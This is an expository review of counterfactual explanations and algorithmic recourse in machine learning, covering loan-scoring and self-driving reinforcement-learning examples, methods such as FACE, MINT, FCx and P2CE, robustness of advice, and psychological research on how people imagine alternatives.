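# Actionable and feasible counterfactual explanations for end-users and developers

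## What a counterfactual explanation is and who uses it

A counterfactual explanation states how an input, a situation or an action would have had to differ for an automated system to give a different result. People reason this way every day, for instance when they conclude that a driver would have avoided an accident by going more slowly. These explanations are appealing in machine learning because they relate a result to facts outside the system, such as an income or a lane on a road, so nobody has to understand the system's mathematics.

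In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year, but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Income is something a person can try to raise. Another counterfactual might be that the applicant would have got the loan if they were ten years younger. This may describe the model just as accurately, but nobody can act on it. *ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals, illustrates the difference with German credit records by showing the closest counterfactual beside one that leaves age and foreign-worker status unchanged.

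In the second case, *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a simulated car that collides with another vehicle on a road with several lanes. At the moment of the crash, either neighbouring lane would have been safe, which gives two counterfactuals: the car would not have crashed had it been in the left lane, or had it been in the right. But the car could only have moved right, because another vehicle occupied the left lane when the car would have had to change lanes. A snapshot of the crash does not show this earlier obstruction.

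### The closest input, and why it may be impossible

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. Training a model means adjusting its internal weights $w$ until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f_w(x')$ the model's output for the altered input and $y'$ the output the person wants. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from $y'$, $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty, and $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. The aim is to find the input nearest to the person's actual one that gets the desired result. In practice the program solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.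 Because the search can get stuck at a point that is only locally the best, Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best answer. The other answers can serve as alternative suggestions.

Everything then depends on what "near" means. Their proposal was

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its own median across the data. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and one for the number of late payments. A rise of £15,000 then costs 1.5, and removing two late payments costs 2. Features that vary a lot between people are cheap to change. Adding up absolute differences, as this formula does, also tends to leave most features exactly where they were, whereas squared differences favour small changes spread over everything.

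A small experiment in the same paper shows that the nearest input can be one that nobody could have. The model predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, with zero as the average result. The search looked for the smallest change to a student's data that would make the prediction zero. Using plain squared distance, it returned race values such as 0.9 and −0.4, although the data contain only 0 for white and 1 for black. After the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the search gave one student a grade-point average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them counted as a short distance.

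The weighted formula no longer produced absurd grades. Grade averages stayed the same, and for the three white students only the exam score changed. For the two black students, though, the closest input had a different exam score and a different race, so the advice was still impossible to follow.

A counterfactual that changes someone's race can be useful even though the person cannot act on it. It shows that the model's output for that person depends on race, which may be grounds for a complaint. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues recognised that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and recommended offering several different counterfactuals. They did not model how one feature affects another, because they thought accurate causal models were hard to build and unnecessary for many uses. Other methods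 search only for changes a person can make.

Distance is a poor measure of effort. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) point out in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* that distance is usually the same in both directions but effort may not be, since spending money is easier than saving it.

### Agents that act over time

A bank's model gives one output for each input, whereas a driving system makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Engineers can train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state*, the situation as its sensors or inputs present it, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that guides the agent towards the behaviour its designers want. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing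 an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

In the highway task that Gajcin and Dusparic used for ACTER, the state consists of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The agent has five actions to choose from: it can move one lane to the left or to the right, accelerate, brake, or carry on as before. Training favours avoiding collisions, keeping a good speed and staying in the rightmost lane. The agent is after the total reward over time, not the reward of the next step alone. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write this total, the return, as

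$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

Both the agent's policy and its environment can be random. A policy may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it may assign probabilities to several actions, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. On the highway, the other vehicles behave independently of the agent, so the same action in the same state can lead to different results. A better policy can choose better actions but cannot make the other drivers more predictable because, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) stresses, the environment alone fixes the probabilities of moving from one state to another, given the action.

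A counterfactual can alter either the agent's situation or its past actions. A *counterfactual state* is a changed situation in which the agent would choose another action, as in "had the car been in the right lane". A *counterfactual action sequence* is a changed series of past actions that would have led to another outcome, as in "had the car changed lane to the right two steps earlier".

### What makes a counterfactual good

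Researchers judge counterfactuals by a handful of properties, most of which they first defined for one-step models and then had to adapt to agents.

| Property | Meaning | Loan | Simulated car |
|--|--|--|--|
| Validity | The change really produces the desired result | At £45,000 the model's output is approval | With the changed action there is no crash |
| Proximity | The total change is small | £15,000 more income, where £25,000 would also do | A slight reduction in speed, where a large one would also do |
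| Sparsity | Few features or actions change | Income only | One action out of the last five |
| Plausibility | The changed case resembles cases that occur in the data | Other applicants have this profile | Traffic like this does arise |
| Actionability | Only things open to change do change, in directions open to them | Savings may change, birthplace may not | The car's own lane may change, the other cars' lanes may not |
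| Feasibility | The change is actionable and also attainable from the starting point, given time, resources and causal links | The applicant can reach the income before needing the loan | The lane is free when the car has to move |
| Reachability | The agent can get from its actual state to the counterfactual one through its own actions | (a property for agents) | A short series of driving actions leads there |

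The first three are easy to measure. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) measures proximity as the sum of the absolute changes and sparsity as the number of changed features. These measures can favor different counterfactuals, since one large change is sparser than several slight ones, but the slight ones may add up to less.

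Plausibility and actionability are easy to confuse, but a counterfactual can have one without the other. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference, while students from other countries with the same field and academic record get visas. The counterfactual "had you been born elsewhere" describes a realistic person, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a loan applicant on a low income could close every credit account and put all available money into one deposit. The applicant can take each step, but the resulting profile may resemble hardly anyone in the bank's records. Karimi and colleagues note that a model may fail to classify such a case with high confidence.

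Actionability involves more than a list of forbidden features. The same survey separates features a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as a birthplace. Some features can change in only one direction, as age can only increase. Other changes depend on a further fact. For example, someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.

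Authors disagree most about the word "feasibility". Karimi and colleagues use it as a synonym for actionability. Sabu and colleagues also require a feasible counterfactual to respect known causal links, and they treat plausibility separately. The causal condition is useful because it rules out advice such as obtaining a master's degree while staying the same age, an example repeated in Gajcin and Dusparic's 2022 survey. A person can work for a degree, and other people of that age have one, but this person cannot earn it without growing older. The definition should also include time and money, because a pay rise that takes six years is causally possible but of little use to someone who needs the loan this spring.

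For agents, *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) measures reachability as the number of actions between one state and another, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes the measure the same way. Reachability can differ sharply from proximity. In Frozen Lake, a small test world in which an agent crosses a grid, an attempt to move on an icy square may leave the agent where it was, so a state that differs by a single square can still be hard to reach. Conversely, a state that looks very different may be two actions away.

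Counterfactuals can follow causal rules more easily for agents than for a bank's applicants. Gajcin and Dusparic note that the causal rules are part of an agent's environment, so a counterfactual built from the actions available there follows them automatically. A bank rarely has a causal model of its applicants' lives. Plausibility is harder to achieve for agents, because they learn without a fixed set of training examples to compare an altered state with.

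### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) groups people by their role in relation to a system. Decision subjects, the people the system makes decisions about, need an explanation they can understand and use for recourse, which is the ability to change an unfavourable decision to a favourable one through their own actions. Operators use the system's output in their own decisions, often in real time, and need a quick explanation that fits the case in front of them. Developers need technical detail that is faithful to the model so they can debug and refine it. The paper also includes validators, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a related demand from regulators and auditors for documentation that shows compliance. One person can have several of these roles.

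Developers and the public may ask different questions after a failure. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The Gajcin and Dusparic survey suggests that developers would want to know which parameters or input features contributed, so that they could repair the system, while a member of the public would be more likely to ask whether the car failed to recognise the person. People may also define failure differently. ACTER uses a failure function, which either a developer or a user can set, to mark each state as a failure or not. For example, a developer might mark collisions as failures, while a passenger might mark driving too fast for comfort.

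Actionability therefore matters differently to end-users and developers. A loan applicant has to accept the model as it is and cannot act on a counterfactual that requires a different birthplace. A developer, who can change the model, may learn more from that counterfactual than from any other, because it exposes a dependence that should not be there. In the crash, the free right lane matters to the developer because it shows that the policy could have avoided the collision by changing lanes. If neither lane had been open, the mistake would have to lie earlier in the trajectory, in some other action, or outside the agent's control.

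Diagnosing a past decision and advising on a future one are different tasks, although the sentences can look almost the same. "Had your income been higher, you would have been approved" is about a decision already made. "If you increase your income, you will be approved" is a forecast, which psychologists and computer scientists sometimes call a prefactual. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting a decision by their purpose. Recourse aims to change a future decision, as when a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview and looks for one. To contest a decision is to try to get a past one revoked, which requires evidence of an error, whether or not the applicant has anything to improve.

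Unlike the diagnosis, the forecast assumes that the world will stay the same. A bank may tighten its conditions while the applicant is still working towards the old ones. For agents, the Gajcin and Dusparic paper on ACTER measures the diagnosis and the forecast separately. Validity measures whether the changed actions would have prevented the crash in the same episode, with every other vehicle behaving as it did. Stochastic uncertainty is the probability that those actions avoid failure when chance events vary. A lane change that prevents the crash in the replay could cause one on the next drive if a faster car is coming up behind.

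## How to compute changes a person can make

Take a bank that scores loan applicants with a simple formula, in thousands of dollars:

$$\text{score} = 2\cdot\text{income} + \text{savings} - \text{debt}$$

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 82. An applicant with an income of $40,000, savings of $5,000 and a debt of $15,000 scores 70, 12 points short. Each extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points, while each $1,000 of new savings or repaid debt adds 1. The smallest single change that would secure approval is therefore a $6,000 rise in income, and a search for the smallest total change would return the same result.

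The formula contains no information about whether this applicant can earn another $6,000. Researchers have taken that information from limits on each feature, from the records of other people, from a model of cause and effect, and from the applicant.

### Limits on each feature

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build the limits into the search. Their method is for linear classifiers, models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as this bank does. It needs the weights, the person's features, a set of actions open to that person and a cost for each action. It then solves

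$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

where $x$ is the person's current features, $a$ the list of changes, $A(x)$ the set of permitted changes and $f$ the model's decision, with $+1$ for approval. The only permitted change to a fixed feature is zero, one-way features can move in one direction only, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number.

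The program lays out a grid of permitted values for each feature, and a standard solver picks the combination that wins approval with the least effort. If no combination would win approval, the solver proves that. Solving took less than a tenth of a second in the experiments. To offer a choice, the program rules out the combination of features it has just changed and solves again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset.

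Suppose the applicant's income can rise by at most 3 and savings cannot change. Raising income to 43 adds 6 points, so debt must also fall by 6, to 9. If debt could fall by only 5, the solver would prove that this applicant has no way to get approved. Most other methods cannot prove this, so when their search fails, a workable change may still exist.

A regulator or a bank can use the same calculation to audit a model before anyone applies. Ustun and colleagues measured difficulty by percentiles: a cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles of the population. They ran three audits on credit data:

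- With records of 30,000 credit card holders, they varied a setting that makes a model use fewer features. It hardly affected accuracy, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted. A bank could restore recourse by asking about recent defaults instead.
- With records of 150,000 borrowers, they trained one model on all ages and another without people under 35. For young adults the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.
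- With 1,000 German credit records, they left gender out of the model. The cost of recourse still differed between comparable men and women.

A proof that a person has no recourse depends on the limits set on the allowed changes. Limits that are too tight can rule out changes the person could make, while loose limits can hide the fact that the only recourse is a drastic change. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits because drastic changes then show up as high values of the cost function. Their proof also does not apply to non-linear models. A linear approximation of such a model near the person's data may help find a change, but it cannot prove that none exists.

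Limits on single features can also allow odd advice. The audit of 150,000 borrowers treated every feature as actionable except age and number of dependents. The flipset for a 28-year-old included cutting the number of payments 30–59 days late from one to zero, and raising the number 60–89 days late from zero to one. A borrower cannot undo a late payment, and paying even later is bad advice.

### Routes through other people's records

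A suggested profile can respect every limit set on the changes and still not resemble any real person's. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) object to advice that tells a life insurance applicant with a severe disability to do more sport, or a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary without first gaining skills. They look for a path to the suggested profile that moves in small steps between similar people in the data.

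FACE needs the data, a model that outputs probabilities, an estimate of density (how crowded the data are around any point), a distance measure and a maximum step length. It also needs a rule that forbids steps such as growing younger. The program treats each record as a point in a network and links two records if they are close enough and the rule allows the step. In one version, each link has the weight

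$$w_{ij} = f\!\left(\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\right)\cdot \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

which is the length of the step multiplied by a penalty $f$ that grows as the density $\hat p$ at its midpoint falls. Poyiadzi and colleagues used the negative logarithm as the penalty. A step of length 2 then costs about 1.4 where the density is 0.5, and about 6 where it is 0.05. The possible destinations are records in crowded regions that the model approves with enough confidence. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, picks the cheapest route to one of them.

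In the loan example, suppose the bank's records include people with income, savings and debt of (41, 5, 13), (42, 6, 12) and (43, 6, 10). They score 74, 78 and 82, so the applicant could move through the first two profiles to the third and get the loan. A profile of (46, 5, 15) also scores 82, but FACE cannot suggest it if nobody in the records who earns 46 owes that much, because it only suggests profiles that are already in the records. Poyiadzi and colleagues also give a practical reason to stay in regions with many records, which is that someone who gets a loan based on an unusual profile may be more likely to default.

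The original tests of FACE were limited. On an artificial dataset, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser settings produced a good one, and still looser settings produced a bad one. On images of handwritten digits, the route changed a zero into an eight by way of other zeros. The tests did not check whether the routes match changes that really happen, a question left for later work. This is a serious gap because the records show different people at one moment, and perhaps none of them ever moved from one profile to the next. In *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations*, Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) also point out that a route through a crowded region may not suit people whose circumstances differ from the majority's.

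*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a common implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so the researchers had to use a sample. For 30,000 records, there are 900 million pairs to store. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes a later method that scores a continuous path by how improbable the profiles along it are.

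### Following cause and effect

In the first calculation, savings stayed at 5 when income rose. In life, people who earn more often save more. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, therefore looks for the cheapest set of *interventions*. An intervention sets one feature and lets the features that depend on it respond. The method, called MINT (recourse through minimal interventions), needs a causal model with an equation for each feature, a list of permitted interventions and their costs. It solves

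$$\min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A;x^F)\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x^{SCF})\neq h(x^F),\quad x^{SCF}=\mathbb F_A\bigl(\mathbb F^{-1}(x^F)\bigr)$$

Here $x^F$ is the person's actual profile, $x^{SCF}$ is the profile after the interventions $A$, and $h$ is the model's decision. The equations $\mathbb F$ compute a person's features from their background circumstances, and $\mathbb F^{-1}$ recovers those circumstances from the features. $\mathbb F_A$ is the same set of equations after the interventions replace some of them.

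Suppose each extra 1 of income adds 0.5 to savings, so that savings = 0.5·income + $u$, where $u$ covers everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out $u$ from the actual data. Savings are 5 and income is 40, so $u$ is −15.
2. Set income to 43 and keep $u$ fixed.
3. Recalculate savings, which become 6.5.

The score is now 77.5, so debt has to fall by 4.5 instead of 6. Without the limit on income, raising it by 4.8 would be enough on its own, compared with 6 in the first calculation.

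Causal links can also make the recommended change insufficient. The better-paid job might be in an expensive city, where each extra 1 of income takes 0.5 out of savings. After the recommended rise of 6, savings would fall to 2 and the score would reach only 79. The applicant would follow the advice exactly and still not get the loan. *Algorithmic Recourse* points out that advice that ignores causes can require more change than necessary or fail to achieve the desired result.

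This method's weakness is its causal model. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) lists the assumptions behind the calculation: no hidden factor affects several features at once, the unexplained part of each equation is added on, and the equations can be inverted. The first assumption is the hardest to defend, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that it can be unrealistic when researchers learn the model from data. Suppose that people from wealthy families have higher incomes and higher savings, but a pay rise does nothing for savings. The data would still show income and savings rising together, but the applicant who earned 3 more and repaid 4.5 would score 80.5 and miss the loan. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) notes that some researchers use plausibility or a measure of uncertainty instead,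 because they cannot always recover the causal links.

### Limits and costs that the person states

The algorithm user feedback-based counterfactual explanation (UFCE) lets a person choose which features may change and set a range for each. A bank applicant who looks after a parent can therefore rule out working longer hours, a limit the bank would not know about. UFCE finds similar people whom the model approves and narrows the ranges to values that occur among them. It tries changing one feature at a time, then two or three together. It chooses the combinations using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another.

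Suppose the applicant accepts an income of up to 43 and a debt as low as 9. Either change alone brings the score only to 76, which is not enough, so UFCE tries changing both. It sets the income, predicts a matching debt from the other records and keeps the result only if the debt falls within the applicant's range. This is better than treating features as independent, but mutual information measures association, not causation. If banks lend more to people who earn more, the prediction will pair a higher income with a higher debt, when the applicant needs a lower one. The experiments with UFCE also simulated people's limits instead of asking people for them.

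People differ in what they find hard as well as in what they can do. Suppose this applicant finds it as hard to earn an extra $1,000 as to repay $3,000. Raising income by $6,000 is then as hard as repaying $18,000, so the best single change is now to repay $12,000, which cuts the debt to $3,000, although the bank's formula is the same as before. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* belongs to a line of work that tries to learn from each person how hard they find different changes.

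How easily a method can use these answers depends on its design. In FACE, a limit such as "I will not change jobs" only removes links from the network, but new costs require rebuilding it. Salimi and colleagues argue that it also takes people considerable mental effort to specify requirements, or to search a varied list of suggestions for one that works. They instead sort features in advance into four categories of actionability and use these to word the advice.

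### One budget for everything

The plans so far treat earning, saving and repaying as separate changes, although the money for saving and repaying comes from the same household budget. The causal plan needs $1,500 more in savings and $4,500 less debt, which is $6,000 in total. The pay rise brings in only $3,000 a year before tax, so the plan takes two years even if the applicant puts all of it towards savings and debt. Splitting the money differently does not help, because a dollar saved and a dollar repaid add the same amount to the score.

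The applicant might try to go faster by using savings to pay off debt, but this doesn't raise the score, because each point gained from lower debt is lost from lower savings. Suppose the applicant follows the earlier plan of 3 more income and 6 less debt, but takes 5 of the 6 from savings. The applicant ends with an income of 43, no savings and a debt of 9, and scores 77. Ustun and colleagues recognise that someone can follow the advice in their flipsets and still fail by changing a feature that isn't listed, since flipsets list only the features that should change. They suggest also listing the features that must stay the same.

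A budget is easy to add to their kind of search, but someone has to think of it first. One more constraint would require new savings and repayments together to be no larger than the extra income. With one year available and a rise of at most 3, the best possible score would then be 79, and the solver would prove that the applicant cannot qualify that year.

The order and pace of the steps also matter. For example, a pay rise has to come before the repayments it funds. Galwaduge and Samarabandu describe research on sequential recourse, which gives advice in stages. Some of this research addresses people who complete only part of a plan and need new advice from the point they have reached.

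### Newer searches, and what they count as feasible

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It trains a neural network to produce the changed profile directly. The network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses a profile into a few numbers and expands them again. Training penalizes outputs that do not get the desired decision, lie far from the original profile, change many features or fall in regions with little data. The program copies features such as race from the original, so the network cannot alter them.

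FCx uses two kinds of causal constraints. Experts can write *hard* constraints, for example that age cannot fall and that a person with more education must be older. For *soft* constraints, the PC algorithm tests which features are statistically independent of one another and builds a causal graph from the results. Training then encourages linked features to vary together and unlinked ones not to.

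Markou and colleagues tested FCx on two sets of US census records (32,561 and 199,522 people), 20,512 law school records and about 900,000 records from Folktables, a newer census collection. They compared it with ten other methods, two of which were versions of the same method. Every FCx suggestion got the desired decision. Their "feasibility score" is the percentage of suggestions that obeyed the coded rule. The rule combined age and education in the census data, and entrance exam score and school tier in the law school data.

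| Dataset | FCx | Best other method | FACE |
|--|--|--|--|
| Adult (census) | 82.9% | 70.4% | 30.8% |
| KDD Census | 90.8% | 88.4% | 71.0% |
| Law School | 94.6% | 85.5% | 70.7% |
| Folktables | 84.3% | 68.0% | 4.4% |

The soft constraints made a real difference in places. On Folktables, the score was 71.2% without them.

These feasibility scores are less impressive than they sound. Markou and colleagues trained FCx on the same rule they used to score it, and most of the other methods had no such training. Even with training, FCx scored 74.9% on the Adult data under the simpler rule that age must not fall, so about a quarter of its suggestions made the person younger. A search with fixed limits, like that of Ustun and colleagues, would never suggest this. The rule is also weak, because a person who gains a doctorate and ages by only one year satisfies it.

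De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, produce a set of trade-offs instead of a single best answer. A counterfactual is *Pareto-optimal* if no other one is at least as good on every measure and better on some. Suppose the applicant wants to change few things, but also wants to avoid any large change:

| Plan | Features changed | Largest change |
|--|--|--|
| Income +6 | 1 | 6 |
| Income +4, debt −4 | 2 | 4 |
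| Income +3, savings +3, debt −3 | 3 | 3 |

All three plans reach 82, and none is better than another on both measures. Repaying 12 of debt also reaches 82, but it is worse than the first plan, so it is excluded.

P2CE searches a grid of possible changes and uses SHAP values, which divide a model's output into contributions from each feature, to rule out branches. It stops exploring a branch if even the largest contributions from the remaining features would not bring the output to the threshold. It also discards unusual profiles with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that can separate an outlier from the other data in a few splits. Because the SHAP estimate is approximate, the search can miss some of the best answers.

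De Oliveira and colleagues compared P2CE with MAPOCAM, the earlier method it extends, and with DiCE, which is designed to give varied suggestions. They included NICE, which adapts similar records, only in tests that used a single measure of effort. They generated advice for 50 rejected people from each of three datasets: German Credit (1,000 people), Taiwan credit card data (30,000) and Adult (48,000). For a neural network trained on the Taiwan data, 1% of P2CE's suggestions were outliers, against 11% for MAPOCAM and 93% for DiCE. P2CE took 0.8 seconds on average and MAPOCAM took 119, but P2CE's trade-offs were slightly worse than MAPOCAM's. On hypervolume, a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the whole set of suggestions, P2CE got 0.39, MAPOCAM 0.41 and DiCE 0.27. The gap was wider for a tree-based model on Adult, where P2CE scored 0.48 and MAPOCAM 0.58.

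One example in the paper shows the limits of such measurements. An unmarried person who worked 30 hours a week had received the unfavourable prediction. Two of DiCE's four suggestions included working 97 hours a week, which de Oliveira and colleagues rightly call implausible. P2CE suggested a capital gain of $7,520 with 36 hours of work a week, 52 hours of work a week, or a degree, but all three options also required the person to get married. None of the three was an outlier, since many people in the data are married, and nobody had listed marital status as a feature that must stay fixed. Ustun and colleagues had given marital status as an example of a feature that should not count as actionable.

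In benchmarks like these, a suggestion counts as "feasible" if it satisfies the constraints somebody coded. The tests don't show whether a particular person could carry it out, because the datasets are snapshots with no record of anyone trying the suggested changes.

### Changing the model instead

All these methods take the model as fixed and search for better advice. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead, so that even a simple search gives better advice. Only the developer can do this, and it happens before anyone applies.

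During each round of training, the program picks some training examples and searches for counterfactuals under the current version of the model. It then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the finished counterfactuals and real examples of the desired class. It also uses half-finished counterfactuals, in which the input has barely changed, to train the model to keep its prediction when the input changes slightly.

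Before comparing a real example with a counterfactual, the program gives both the same value for any feature that people cannot change, such as age. It does this by copying the counterfactual's value into the real example, so a difference in that feature is not penalized. The model then has to rely on other features to tell examples apart. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this makes a linear model less sensitive to the protected feature relative to the others. If the bank's formula also counted age, this training would tend to shift weight towards income, savings and debt, and repaying a smaller amount of debt might then make up the shortfall.

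Altmeyer and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training of the same neural network on nine datasets: four artificial ones, four tables of real data and the handwritten digits. Implausibility, measured as the average distance between a counterfactual and real cases of the desired class, fell by about 10% on the California housing data and on both credit datasets, and did not change significantly on Adult. The total distance to a counterfactual that left a protected feature unchanged fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit, the larger set of borrower records that Ustun and colleagues also used, and by 44% on the housing data. But it rose by 18% on the credit card default data and by 35% on the digits. They think the likely reason for the increases is that more realistic counterfactuals lie further away.

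The reduction in effort therefore varies widely around its average of about 18%, and a bank would have to test the effect on its own data. The theory did not always hold for neural networks either. On Give Me Some Credit, the model became more sensitive to age, the protected feature, even though the advice took less effort to follow. The method handles limits on one feature at a time, so it does not account for links between features, such as age and education.

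### Why advice expires

Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, but banks retrain their models as new data arrive. Suppose the applicant can score exactly 82 either by raising income by 6 or by raising income by 3 and repaying 6 of debt. While the applicant works on one of these plans, the bank retrains its model. The new formula multiplies income by 1.5 instead of 2, and the new threshold is 60. The first plan now scores 59 and fails, while the second scores 60.5 and succeeds, which the applicant could not have predicted from the original formula.

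*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) discusses four kinds of robustness from earlier research. Advice should remain valid after the model is retrained and across different models that perform equally well. It should still work if the person carries it out imperfectly, and similar people should get similar advice.

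Chukwu and colleagues tested what happens when people don't carry out a suggested change exactly. They added random noise to counterfactuals from four methods for measurements over time, such as heart signals, and found the counterfactuals highly sensitive to it. They also criticise the usual measures of quality, which were developed for static tables and ignore time. If a patient with diabetes eats fewer carbohydrates now, later blood sugar readings change as well, so a method should work out those effects before it checks the new prediction.

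Searches for the easiest change make advice fragile because they stop as soon as the decision changes. Every loan plan above scores exactly 82, and most of P2CE's suggestions in the marriage example only just reached the required probability of 0.5. A developer can require a margin, either by raising the threshold in P2CE or by adding the buffer that Ustun and colleagues propose. A 3-point margin would protect the applicant if the bank raised its threshold from 82 to 85, but it would require another $3,000 in repayments and might still not be enough if the bank changed the weights.

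## Which changes people readily imagine, and how they rate advice

People tend to make similar changes when they imagine how an outcome could have been different, whereas a search program picks changes using a cost function, other people's records or a causal model. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reviews experiments in which people tended to imagine undoing exceptional events more than normal ones, events within someone's control more than events outside it, and actions more than failures to act. For example, people think an investor who loses money by switching shares has more to regret than one who loses money by keeping them.

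Most of the evidence comes from short stories that end badly. In one, a drunk driver hits a man who is driving home by an unusual route. Readers tend to imagine that the man had taken his usual one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Regretted Situations Involving Controllable Versus Uncontrollable Events* retells a 1991 story about a Mr Bianchi, who gets home too late to save his wife from a heart attack. On the way, he has an asthma attack, breaks his glasses and has to go back to the office for a spare pair, and stops at a bar for a beer. Readers were more likely to imagine him skipping the beer than avoiding the asthma attack or the broken glasses.

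According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, people are more inclined to imagine changing a late event than an early one, including in cases where both changes would have had an identical effect on the outcome. Byrne limits this to events that don't cause one another, such as separate coin tosses. When each event causes the next, people tend to imagine changing the first.

Byrne's explanation is that people easily imagine a change when there is a ready alternative, such as the usual route for someone who took an unusual one. A ready alternative also affects what people see as the cause. In another of the stories, a runner takes a legal painkiller for a sore ankle, tires because of its side effects and loses a race by milliseconds. People blamed the painkiller more if the runner could have taken one without side effects, and less if the alternative had the same side effects,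 although the drug did the same harm either way. A refusal letter that mentions one easy change might likewise lead applicants to overestimate how much that feature affected the decision, though the experiment did not test refusal letters.

### The two envelopes

People who live through a failure imagine different changes from people who read about it. Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues (2007) showed this in eight studies, reported in *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*. Players could win a reward by solving a multiplication problem in a short time. They first chose one of two sealed envelopes, after being told that one held an easy problem and the other a difficult one. Both problems were nearly impossible in the time allowed, so the players failed, according to *Shoulda, Woulda, Coulda…*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research. The players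 then wrote down at least one way things could have gone better. Other participants read a story about someone who made the same choice and failed, and did the same for that person.

Readers tended to change the choice, wishing the player had picked the other envelope, whereas players tended to change the conditions, for instance by wishing for a calculator. The difference remained when nobody could have blamed the players for the choice, which suggests that they were not just protecting their pride. *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas* (Pighin, Byrne and Tentori, 2021) describes a later experiment in which observers who watched a player fail also changed the conditions, although they had no pride at stake. Girotto and colleagues think that players and readers simply have different information, since a player has struggled with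 the sum and a reader knows little more than the choice.

Pighin and colleagues found a similar difference between players and readers in three two-player games. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, each player decides whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. Each gets three chocolates if both cooperate and one if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets five. Players who cooperated and got nothing mostly imagined that the other player had cooperated. Readers of a story with the same bad ending tended to imagine that the main character had decided differently. Changing the main character's decision would have gained that character one chocolate, while changing the other player's would have gained three, so readers were not just looking for the biggest improvement.

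In a 2025 follow-up to the envelope experiments, Byrne and Deighan tested only readers. Participants read about a friend who picked envelope A, which held a multiplication problem such as 67 × 83, and failed to solve it in her head in 30 seconds. Envelope B held an easier one, such as 7 × 3. Participants then completed the best explanation she could give, which began with either "it wouldn't have happened if" or "it happened because". After "if", they mentioned her choice of envelope more often than anything outside her control. After "because", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit, the ban on pen and paper, or bad luck, as often as things within it.

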